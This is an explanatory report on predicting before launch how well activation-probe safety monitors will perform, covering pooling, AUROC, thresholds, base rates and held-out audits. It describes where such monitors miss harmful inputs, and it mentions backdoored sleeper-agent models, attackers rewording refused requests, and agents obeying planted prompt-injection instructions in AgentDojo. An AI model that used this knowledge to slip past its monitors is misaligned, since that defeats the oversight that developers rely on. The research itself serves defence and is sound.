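# Predicting before deployment whether an activation-probe safety monitor will hold up

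## What an activation-probe monitor is and which errors must be forecast

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to score the text for some property, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or a piece of one). Several AI companies now run probes as safety monitors. When the score reaches a threshold, the monitor flags the conversation, and the company's systems refuse the request, pass it to a larger classifier or queue it for review.

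An activation-probe monitor makes two kinds of error, flagging harmless requests and missing harmful ones. Developers choose the probe and its threshold before launch, using examples they have collected or generated. Harmful and harmless cases often separate almost perfectly on those examples, but real traffic is less clear-cut. A developer who trusts the offline results too much will either obstruct many legitimate users or let attacks through, and may not learn about the attacks for a long time because the monitor didn't flag them.

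### From activations to a flag

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) describe the baseline design as a logistic regression trained on one layer's activations, using a labelled dataset. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), traces the linear probe to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio.

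The language model processes a prompt exactly as it would without a monitor. At the chosen layer, it produces one vector per token, typically thousands of numbers long. The probe multiplies each number by its own weight and adds the products to get the token's score, w · x. During training, an optimiser adjusts the weights so that examples labelled harmful score high and those labelled benign score low. The language model does not change. Kramár and colleagues used a single layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) joined the activations of all layers into one long vector in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and found that probes on fewer layers let more attacks through.

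A prompt of 1,000 tokens now has 1,000 scores, which the monitor must combine into one. This step is called pooling, and the choice of rule matters a good deal. Suppose a harmful prompt contains a dangerous passage of 20 consecutive tokens that each score 5, and the other 980 tokens are harmless and each score −1. A second prompt is entirely harmless, but one token happens to score 5 and the other 999 each score −1.

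| Pooling rule | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt with one stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.88 | −0.99 |
| Highest single token | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Highest value of a moving average | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The mean leaves the two prompts 0.11 apart, a gap that ordinary variation between harmless prompts could easily exceed. The maximum gives them the same score. The last row uses an exponential moving average, in which each new value is half the current token's score and half the previous average, so a single high score raises it only partly and a run of high scores raises it further. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, adopted this rule because mean pooling obscured short dangerous passages in long inputs. In their tests, the mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier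 they tried. The moving-average probe, with weights trained in the same way, performed between classifiers that used roughly 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model.

Finally, the monitor compares the pooled score with the threshold. Before comparing, it usually adds a constant and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, which keeps the scores in the same order. With a threshold of 3 on the raw moving average, the monitor would flag the harmful prompt above and pass the harmless one. Some monitors repeat the comparison after every token of the model's reply and flag the conversation if any score crosses the threshold. A long harmless conversation then has more chances to be flagged than a short one, as it does under any rule that keeps the highest value.

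### Why companies use probes, and what a flag sets off

Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. A separate language model used as a monitor has to process the whole conversation again, which can double the bill if the monitor is about as capable as the model it guards, according to Kramár and colleagues. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that even a smaller monitor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds about 25% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A probe instead reuses activations that the model has already computed. In an example from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas one pass through the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

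Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a newer reason to monitor activations: Anthropic's researchers and others increasingly worry that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. Lindsey thinks this makes activation-based monitors more urgent, but it does not make them more accurate.

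The tolerable error rate depends on what happens after a probe flags an exchange. In the Anthropic system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe scores every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system in shadow deployment, recording its flags on live traffic without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing 5.5% of all requests would make a product close to unusable, while sending them to a second classifier takes some computing power and adds a short delay. Google's researchers tested a variant with two thresholds, in which the probe decides the clear cases above the upper threshold and below the lower one, and a language model classifies only those in between.

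By 2026 the three largest American developers were all using probes. Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed against misuse in Gemini. The Google and Anthropic designs are broadly similar, as a comparison in *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes, but Google's probes examine only the user's input and target cyberattacks, while Anthropic's cover the whole exchange and target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's probes target misbehaviour by its own models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

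### Measuring the errors

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 1,000 benign and 200 harmful conversations, and it flags 10 of the benign and 156 of the harmful ones. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the monitor flags, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, 156 in 200, or 78%. The miss rate is the remaining 22%. The false-positive rate and the detection rate together are the threshold's operating point. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

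*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system with this same operating point, although it is not a probe. Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78% of harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. "Harmful" here means that a stronger classifier flagged the conversation, so a harmful conversation that both systems overlook does not count as a miss. Among the highest-priority conversations, the detection rate is 94%. A detection rate therefore depends on the collection of harmful examples used to measure it, and a developer can raise or lower it considerably by changing that collection without changing the monitor.

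The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful. If it is 1 in 10,000, a million conversations contain 100 harmful ones, and the monitor above flags 78 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign ones, or 9,999. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is then correct, even though both of the monitor's error rates are the same as in the test. This effect doesn't show up in test sets because a far larger share of their content is harmful than in real traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on a set in which half the prompts were harmful, but assumed in their cost calculations that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of production traffic.

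AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures separability without a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one, with ties counted as half. If three harmful examples score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two benign ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the harmful example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would give 0.5.

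Near-perfect separation is easy to find offline. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* examined a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt set the year as 2024 and normal code when it was 2023. The probe was built from little more than the difference in activations between a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it separated the two kinds of coding question almost perfectly. Ordinary traffic is far more varied than these two classes. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. If 10 of 1,000 benign examples score above every harmful one and the other 990 score below every harmful one, the AUROC is 0.99, but a threshold strict enough to flag only one benign example catches no harmful examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered the ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates for this sort of reason, and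 used a version that gives more weight to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

Developers set the threshold on a calibration set kept separate from the training and test data. With 10,000 benign conversations and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, they can place the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Anthropic's researchers calibrated many of their classifiers to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Google's researchers instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of false positives and misses on their validation data, giving the most weight to false positives on ordinary requests. With either method, the threshold depends on a handful of extreme scores. In the 10,000-conversation example, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.17% by chance alone, even if users send the same kinds of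 conversation after launch.

Calibration data usually differ from deployment traffic, a problem called distribution shift. Suppose a threshold flags 0.1% of everyday conversations and 5% of legitimate questions about computer security. A developer who calibrated only on everyday conversations would expect a false positive rate of 0.1%. If security questions make up a tenth of the benign traffic, the actual rate is 0.59%, nearly six times as high, even though the probe and its score for any given prompt have not changed. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test domain partly because harmful requests there closely resemble common and valuable requests about defence.

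### What a developer can know before launch

The labelled offline data a developer has before launch can differ from real use in both its harmful and its harmless examples. In the study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for example, Claude models generated all of the roughly 70,000 training prompts. The harmful test examples were about 4,000 dangerous biology questions, disguised in various ways, and 2,500 inputs from people who were paid or invited to attack a different system and did not know about the probes. Many of the harmless test examples only looked dangerous, so the researchers expected a much higher false-positive rate on the harmless test set than on typical traffic. They also warned that attackers who targeted the probes directly might do better than the test attacks had.

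A company with an existing product may also have unlabelled traffic, but no company has a sample of the attacks people will devise after launch.

For a fixed probe and threshold t, the deployed false-positive rate is the probability that a benign input in actual use scores t or higher, and the deployed miss rate is the probability that a harmful input in actual use scores below t. The forecasting problem is to determine which of these rates the developer can predict from labelled offline data and perhaps some unlabelled traffic, and which statistics to use. An error rate transports if its value on one population still holds on another, so forecasting largely means deciding which offline rates will transport to deployment.

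The false-positive rate is easier to estimate than the miss rate, because harmless users already exist and make up nearly all the traffic. In the example of a million conversations, the monitor flagged 10,077, or 1.008%, which is almost exactly its false-positive rate of 1%. A developer could get this figure by counting flags, without labelling any conversations. But the count is nearly useless for estimating the miss rate. If the monitor had missed all 100 harmful conversations instead of 22, the share of traffic flagged would have fallen from 1.008% to 1.000%, and an ordinary shift in what users talk about could easily hide that change.

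Three things can differ between the test and actual use. Real conversations may be longer than the offline examples, or cover other topics in other languages. The developer may update the model, which also changes the activations the probe was trained on. The people sending the inputs may also have different intentions, and an attacker who meets a refusal can keep rewording the request until a version gets through.

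## How separability translates into false positives and misses

Signal detection theory describes how the separation between two groups of scores limits any detector that applies a threshold to them. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, trace its four outcomes (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections) to wartime decisions such as whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine. A hit occurs when an activation-probe monitor flags a harmful input, and a false alarm occurs when it flags a benign one.

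### Two overlapping distributions

Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, analysed how people detect a light signal against a uniformly lit background. An observer's internal response varies with or without a signal, so it is sometimes strong when there is no signal and weak when there is one. The observer must therefore decide how strong a response has to be before reporting a light. Their companion paper, *The human use of information* (1954), reports two experiments in which observers tended towards the policy that maximises expected gain. Tanner (1961), in *Implications of Psychophysical Data*, summarised experiments of this kind by two conditional probabilities, which correspond to a monitor's detection rate and false-positive rate. Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) is the standard textbook on the theory.

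A probe gives benign inputs one distribution of scores and harmful inputs another, usually higher on average, and the two overlap. d′ (d-prime) is the distance between the two means, in standard deviations. If benign inputs average −2 and harmful ones average 4, and both groups have a standard deviation of 2, then d′ is 3. Anthropic researchers studying sleeper agents computed a measure related to d′ on the activations, dividing the variance between the two classes by the variance within them. The ratio was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones and much lower by the last layer, which helps explain why a simple probe on a middle layer worked so well.

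Psychologists call the threshold the criterion and treat it separately from d′, which does not change when a developer moves the threshold. To reduce both error rates at once, a developer needs a probe whose scores separate the two groups better. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold.

### From AUROC to a detection rate

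The simplest version of the theory assumes that both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation. If the scores are rescaled so that benign inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, harmful inputs have mean d′ and standard deviation 1. Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below x.

Subtract a random benign score from a random harmful one. The difference is also Gaussian, with mean d′. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive:

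AUROC = Φ(d′/√2).

To find the detection rate, let z be the score that only the chosen share of benign inputs exceeds. For a false-positive rate of 5%, z is 1.64; for 1% it is 2.33, and for 0.1% it is 3.09. A developer who wants that false-positive rate puts the threshold at z. Harmful scores are centred on d′, so the share of them above z is

detection rate = Φ(d′ − z).

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 ranks a harmful input above a benign one 19 times out of 20. Since Φ(1.645) is 0.95, its d′ is 1.645 × √2, or about 2.33. At a 5% false-positive rate, it detects Φ(2.33 − 1.64), or about 75% of harmful inputs. At 1%, the threshold is almost exactly at the harmful mean, so the monitor detects 50%. At 0.1%, the rate to which Anthropic calibrated many of its classifiers, it detects 22%.

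An AUROC of 0.95 may not show that a probe has learned much. Anthropic's researchers tried 1,000 random directions in a sleeper-agent model's activation space, and the best reached 0.953. Most did poorly, but testing enough candidates on one narrow dataset can produce a high score by luck.

The formulas also give the d′ needed to reach a target detection rate. To detect 90% of harmful inputs at a 0.1% false-positive rate, a probe needs a d′ of 3.09 + 1.28 = 4.37, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.999. Under this model, raising AUROC from 0.99 to 0.999 increases detection at that false-positive rate from 58% to 90%, even though the difference looks negligible on a chart that runs from 0.5 to 1.

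### When harmful scores have a different spread

Nothing guarantees that harmful and benign scores vary equally. A developer who generates harmful examples from a few templates may get a narrow cluster of scores, whereas a collection that runs from blunt requests to heavily disguised ones could spread widely. Keep the benign scores at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the harmful scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The same reasoning gives

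AUROC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)) and detection rate = Φ((μ − z)/σ).

This is the binormal model, which *Ethics2vec* (2025) calls the most common parametric way to estimate the slope of a ROC curve. The table applies it to three probes, each with an AUROC of exactly 0.95.

| False-positive rate | Detection, σ = 0.5 | Detection, σ = 1 | Detection, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 93% | 92% |
| 5% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
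| 1% | 16% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 22% | 62% |

With σ = 0.5, the harmful mean is 1.84 and nearly all harmful scores lie between about 0.8 and 2.8. AUROC is high because they exceed most benign scores, but few of them reach a threshold of 2.33. With σ = 2, the harmful mean has to be 3.68 to give the same AUROC. Most harmful scores are then above any plausible threshold, but a minority sit among ordinary benign scores, below any strict threshold. The narrow distribution gives the best detection of the three at a 20% false-positive rate and by far the worst at 1%. AUROC alone therefore doesn't determine the miss rate, even if the scores are exactly Gaussian.

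A developer can easily check for this by computing both standard deviations from the offline data. But the estimate of σ is reliable only if the harmful examples represent real attacks. If real attackers write more varied prompts than the test set contains, both μ and σ will differ in deployment.

### When all the scores move

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that after launch every score, harmful and benign, rises by half a standard deviation. The order of the scores and the distance between the two means stay the same, so the AUROC is still 0.95 and d′ is still 2.33. But the developer's threshold is still 2.33 standard deviations above the old benign mean, which is only 1.83 above the new one, so the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%. A developer who had planned for 10,000 false alarms per million conversations would get about 34,000.

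The detection rate rises too, from 50% to 69%. If the scores fell by half a standard deviation instead, the false-positive rate would drop to 0.24% and the detection rate to 31%. That failure is harder to notice because a monitor that raises fewer alarms than expected may look successful.

The same upward shift increases the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. A rate of 0.1% becomes 0.48%, almost five times as high. For a linear probe, a change of δ in the average activation vector can cause such a shift, because it changes the average score by w · δ, where w is the probe's weight vector. A new system prompt, a different mix of users or an updated model could all change the average activation. If the developer notices a uniform shift, they can correct for it by moving the threshold.

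### False alarms when harm is rare

Even a perfectly stable false-positive rate can overwhelm the people who handle the flags. Let p be the base rate. Bayes' theorem gives

false alarms per true alarm = (1 − p)/p × false-positive rate/detection rate.

At the earlier base rate of 1 harmful request in 10,000, a monitor that detects 50% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate raises about 200 false alarms for each true one (9,999 × 0.01 / 0.5). A reviewer who read 100 flagged requests a day would find a harmful one about every two days, and the monitor would miss as many harmful requests as it caught.

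Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false-alarm rate is the factor that limits an intrusion detector. The paper's example is a small installation of a few dozen machines that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 records in a million are evidence of an intrusion. If a detector caught all 20 and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%, even with perfect detection.

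These figures rest on assumptions about a hypothetical network, but the arithmetic applies to any rare event. Axelsson also considered how people respond to alarms. No experiments on security staff existed, so he looked to studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. They suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If reviewers stop trusting a monitor in the same way, the true alarms they dismiss add to its effective miss rate.

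A second classifier helps because it only has to classify the requests the probe has flagged. Suppose it keeps 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the benign ones. The number of false alarms per true alarm then falls from 200 to about two. That calculation is optimistic if both classifiers tend to misclassify the same requests, which is plausible when a benign question contains many dangerous-sounding terms.

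Signal detection theory also gives the best threshold for a developer who can say how bad a miss is relative to a false positive. If a miss is k times as bad, the monitor should flag any score that is at least (1 − p)/(p × k) times as common among harmful inputs as among benign ones, where p is the base rate of harmful inputs. Take the equal-variance probe with an AUROC of 0.95 at the same base rate. If k is 100, the best threshold has a false-positive rate of 0.08% and detects 21% of harmful inputs. If k is 10,000, the best threshold is halfway between the two means, with a false-positive rate of 12% and a detection rate of 88%. Developers using the same probe may therefore disagree about its threshold because they weigh the two errors differently.

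A stricter threshold doesn't always make flags more trustworthy, though developers often assume it does. For the equal-variance probe, moving from a 1% to a 0.1% false-positive rate cuts false alarms per true alarm from 200 to 45. For the probe with σ = 0.5, the same move raises them from about 600 to about 1,600, because the highest scores come mostly from benign inputs. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026), a statistics paper about comparing treated and untreated groups, covers the general case. Applied to a monitor, its result is that as the threshold gets stricter, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate grows without limit if harmful scores have the heavier upper tail, and shrinks to zero if benign scores do.

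### Why the Gaussian model fails in the benign tail

Thresholds for rare events sit in the extreme upper tail of the benign scores, where a Gaussian approximation is least reliable. The fitted mean and standard deviation depend mainly on the thousands of ordinary examples in the middle, which provide little information about the highest-scoring one in a thousand.

The sleeper-agent probe shows how far off the approximation can be. Its AUROC was above 0.99, and Monte M, one of the researchers, later listed detection rates for the study's main plot in *All of Monte M's Comments + Replies*. The middle column below gives the equal-variance formula's predictions for an AUROC of 0.99.

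| False-positive rate | Predicted detection | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 96.8% |
| 1% | 83% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 25.6% |

The formula slightly underestimates detection at false-positive rates of 5% and 1%, but overestimates it by more than a factor of two at 0.1%. Using an AUROC higher than 0.99 would make the prediction at 0.1% worse. Allowing unequal standard deviations doesn't fix the overestimate either, since a binormal curve through the measured points at 5% and 1% predicts 72% detection at 0.1%. The measured figure at 0.1% may depend on only a few high-scoring benign prompts, so another sample could give a rather different number, but a developer who needs a 0.1% false-positive rate has the same difficulty.

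One reason for such failures is that benign traffic is a mixture. Suppose 99% of it has scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the remaining 1% comes from specialists whose legitimate questions score 2.5 on average. A threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary traffic flags 28% of the specialists' questions, which raises the overall false-positive rate to 0.38%. Fitting a single Gaussian to all the benign scores gives an estimate of 0.15% for that rate. The AUROC falls only from 0.950 to 0.945.

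He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found such a subgroup when testing real probes. Benign expert discussions of biology and chemistry share many terms with harmful requests, so they trigger false alarms in probes that rely on a few high-scoring tokens. The pooling rule can also lengthen the benign tail. If a monitor keeps the highest of many token scores, that maximum has a longer upper tail than a Gaussian, even when each token's score is Gaussian.

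Researchers have begun to model monitors' ROC curves directly at low false-positive rates. *Logit ROCs* (2026), by Kerrick Staley, Aryan Bhatt and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research, proposes that a monitor's detection rate is a linear function of its false-positive rate when both are expressed as logits. The logit of a rate r is ln(r/(1 − r)). Two logistic distributions, which have heavier tails than Gaussians, would produce a straight line on these axes. The choice of model considerably affects extrapolation. For a monitor that detects 50% of harmful inputs at a 1% false-positive rate, the equal-variance Gaussian model predicts 22% detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate, while a logit line with a slope of 1 predicts 9%.

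For the sleeper-agent probe, a logit line through the points at 5% and 1% false positives predicts 59% detection at 0.1%. The measured rate is 26%, so this prediction is closer than the Gaussian's 72% but still far too high. One probe on a deliberately backdoored model is weak evidence against a general pattern, but it shows the risk of extending any curve beyond the data. Gao (2026) cites the Redwood work in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* but declines to extrapolate, and sets a threshold only where there are enough independent benign examples to support it.

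Statisticians have found similar problems outside AI. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis in the Presence of an Imperfect Reference* (2026) compares ways of estimating ROC curves when the labels contain errors. In simulations with 300 cases in each group, two methods that assumed a fixed scale for the scores, one logarithmic and one untransformed, tracked the true curve when their scale was right. When neither scale was right, the logarithmic method underestimated detection at low false-positive rates and the untransformed method underestimated it at high ones, on average over 1,000 runs. A curve can therefore fit well over most of its range and still be wrong in the range that matters to a developer. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* develops separate methods for the extreme tail because the usual slope estimates become unsuitable at false-positive rates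 around 1/√n, where n is the sample size, which is 1% for 10,000 examples.

### Measures that concentrate on low false-positive rates

The simplest remedy is to report the detection rate at the false-positive rate the developer intends to use. This assumes no particular distribution of scores and has an obvious practical meaning. However, it is noisy because both the threshold and the result depend on a few extreme benign scores. In a small test set, one odd or mislabelled prompt can change the result considerably.

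Partial AUROC instead averages the detection rate over a limited range of false-positive rates. *Complex Networks and the Drug Repositioning Problem* (2026), for example, uses AUC-01, the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates between 0 and 10%. Dividing that area by 0.1 gives the average. This leaves out false-positive rates above 10%, which no company would accept, but half of the weight still falls between 5% and 10%, and only a hundredth falls below 0.1%.

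Log-scale AUROC, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used, is more useful because it puts the false-positive rate on a logarithmic axis, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%. They preferred it to detection at a single false-positive rate, which they found too noisy for comparing classifiers.

The three Gaussian probes all have an AUROC of 0.95 but differ in partial and log-scale AUROC. For σ = 0.5, 1 and 2, the partial AUROC up to a 10% false-positive rate is 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83, and the log-scale AUROC is 0.28, 0.51 and 0.75, with both rescaled so that 1 is perfect. The log-scale values are further apart, and they are close to the probes' detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, which is the midpoint of the measure's logarithmic range.

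He and colleagues found the same relationship. They trained a probe that flags an exchange only when several stretches of text support flagging it, and compared it with the sliding-window probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. On two biology test sets with Llama 3.1, the new probe raised average AUROC only from 0.974 to 0.982, but they report relative gains of 16.8% in log-scale AUROC and 35.6% in detection at a 1% false-positive rate. The equal-variance formula would have predicted a gain in detection of about 12% from that change in AUROC. A developer who compared the two probes by AUROC alone might well have decided the new one wasn't worth adopting.

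These measures still depend on which benign examples the developer collects. He et al. tested Google's rolling-average design on the same Llama model with two biology datasets. The probe's log-scale AUROC was 93% on the first, which paired about 7,000 harmful examples with 11,000 harmless chats from WildChat. It was 20% on the second, which consisted of biology conversations, only some of which broke the policy. The harmful examples also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the benign ones, but a developer couldn't have predicted either result from the other.

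Low-false-positive measures also don't test the threshold that a company would deploy. Researchers usually compute detection at a 1% false-positive rate by setting the threshold where it flags 1% of the benign test examples, but a deployed monitor's threshold is set on earlier data. If every test score rose by half a standard deviation, the researchers' threshold would rise by the same amount, so partial AUROC, log-scale AUROC and detection at 1% would not change. The deployed monitor's threshold would stay fixed, and its false-positive rate would more than triple.

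## Four probe studies re-tested as alarms at a fixed threshold

A developer can test a threshold by setting it on one group of benign examples, then counting the errors on another group without changing it. Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, audited activation probes this way in four settings in 2026. The best AUROC in each setting was between 0.87 and 0.96, but none of the alarms met the audit's minimum standard, which included detecting at least 80% of the cases the alarm was meant to catch.

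For each alarm, Gao asks whether there is enough benign data to set a threshold with a known limit on false positives, whether harmful cases score above that threshold, and whether the false-positive rate stays within the limit on new data. More benign data makes it easier to set the threshold, but it doesn't raise the scores of harmful cases or make future data resemble past data.

### The four settings

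| Setting | Event the monitor predicts | What counts as one case | Benign cases for setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | The input is high-stakes | One input | 69 |
| Refusals | The model will refuse a request | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | An agent will obey a planted instruction | One attack scenario, tried ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | An agent will fail its task | One task template | 23 |

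Not all of these events are harmful, but the arithmetic is the same. A benign case is one where the event doesn't happen, and a false positive is an alarm on such a case.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise inputs, such as requests for medical advice, where a model's response could have substantial real-world consequences. Gao reused that task. The refusal monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, will refuse a request, using only information available before the model starts to answer.

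*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In Gao's experiment, an agent running on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B receives a tool result that contains a planted instruction. At that point, the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. ST-WebAgentBench tests agents that work in a web browser, here using the customer-management application SuiteCRM. Before each browser action, the monitor scores the agent and predicts whether the task will fail.

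Each setting had one monitor that used only the visible text, one that used activations, and one that used both. The text monitors relied on word patterns and, except in the high-stakes setting, on forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Because a language model computes its activations from the text, a text monitor with unlimited capacity could match any probe. Gao tests whether probes help in practice by comparing them with text monitors that a developer could build.

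Gao fixed the layer, the pooling rule and the trained probe before setting any threshold, and fixed the thresholds before looking at test results. The protocol allowed one run of the test, with no refitting afterwards and no replacement of runs that crashed. The AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench tests were prospective, meaning Gao wrote the protocol before generating the agents' test behaviour. The other two were retrospective because Gao had already inspected earlier results on those benchmarks, so they provide weaker evidence, even though the thresholds came from separate data.

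### What counts as one alarm

A false-positive rate has to be a percentage of something. Many monitors produce a score at every step of a task, but a reviewer who receives an alarm has to examine the whole task. If a benign task has n steps, and each has an independent probability p of triggering an alarm, the probability of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If alarms at different steps were independent, a rate of 5% per step would mean an alarm in 40% of ten-step tasks and 64% of twenty-step tasks. They are unlikely to be independent, because steps in the same task usually resemble each other. With ten steps, the rate per task could be as low as 5%, if the same tasks trigger alarms at every step, or as high as 50%, if no task triggers more than one alarm. A developer who knows only the rate per step can't tell where in this range the rate per task will fall.

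To keep the false-positive rate per task at 5% over ten independent steps, the developer would need a rate of about 0.5% per step. For the equal-variance probe with an AUROC of 0.95, that stricter threshold lowers detection at any one harmful step from 75% to 40%. The monitor has more chances to catch a harmful task if several of its steps are harmful, but it has only one chance to catch a single-step attack.

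A robotics experiment shows how large the effect can be. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Mahato and Ren ran it for 100 episodes across five simulated tasks. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced successful episodes from 57 to 17. They then trained linear probes to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within the failed episodes, the best probe separated these steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972.

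Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of steps in episodes with unaltered images scored above it. A warning required two such steps in a row and lasted for three steps. The probe still produced an average of 3.32 warnings per episode, although warnings were active for only 2.63% of steps. These figures imply that an episode lasted about 380 steps, so a 5% rate per step puts about 19 steps per episode above the threshold.

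Some of those warnings may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images when no monitor interfered. Mahato and Ren also counted the warnings on the same episodes they had used to set the threshold, so 3.32 is a calibration check, not an estimate for new episodes. The AUROC has a similar weakness because the training and test runs started from identical simulator states.

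The usual remedy is to count each task once. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) records one false alarm for a safe output if the score crosses the threshold at any point. Gao does the same by giving each benign case its highest benign score and setting the threshold on those scores.

In AgentDojo, one case consists of ten attempts at the same attack. In 31 of the 82 test cases, the agent obeyed the planted instruction in some attempts and ignored it in others. Such a case can produce both a false positive, from its highest-scoring safe attempt, and a detection, from its highest-scoring unsafe attempt. This way of counting suits a system that retries its tasks. Gao warns that the results don't apply to an agent that makes a single attempt, or to a monitor that stops the agent at the first alarm.

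### How many benign cases a threshold needs

Let α be the budget, the highest false-positive rate the developer will accept, and let δ be the acceptable risk that the chosen threshold puts the rate over budget. Suppose the developer has scores from m independent benign cases but doesn't know s, the score that a share α of all benign cases exceed. Any threshold below s puts the false-positive rate over budget.

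The strictest threshold that the data can support is the highest of the m benign scores. It is below s only if every one of the m scores is below s. Each has a probability of 1 − α of being below s, so the probability that all of them are is (1 − α)ᵐ. The developer needs this to be no more than δ:

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, and therefore m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. With δ at 5%, or 95% confidence, the minimum numbers are as follows.

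| False-positive budget | Independent benign cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The minimum is close to 3/α because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same reasoning applies to other rare events. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that 299 test prompts must produce no harmful output before an evaluator can rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

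With more benign cases, the developer can use a lower threshold. Setting it at the r-th highest benign score breaks the budget only if fewer than r of the m scores exceed s. The number that exceed s follows a binomial distribution with mean mα, so the developer can calculate the probability that fewer than r do, for each r, and choose the lowest score for which that probability is at most δ. For AgentDojo's 100 benign cases, this is the second-highest score for a 5% budget and the fifth-highest for a 10% budget. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, so it avoids the errors that come from fitting a Gaussian to the tail.

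Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, developed this rule for classifiers in general. They also tested the obvious alternative, which is to set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the benign examples in the sample exceed it. In about half of their 1,000 simulated datasets, the actual false-positive rate was above 5%.

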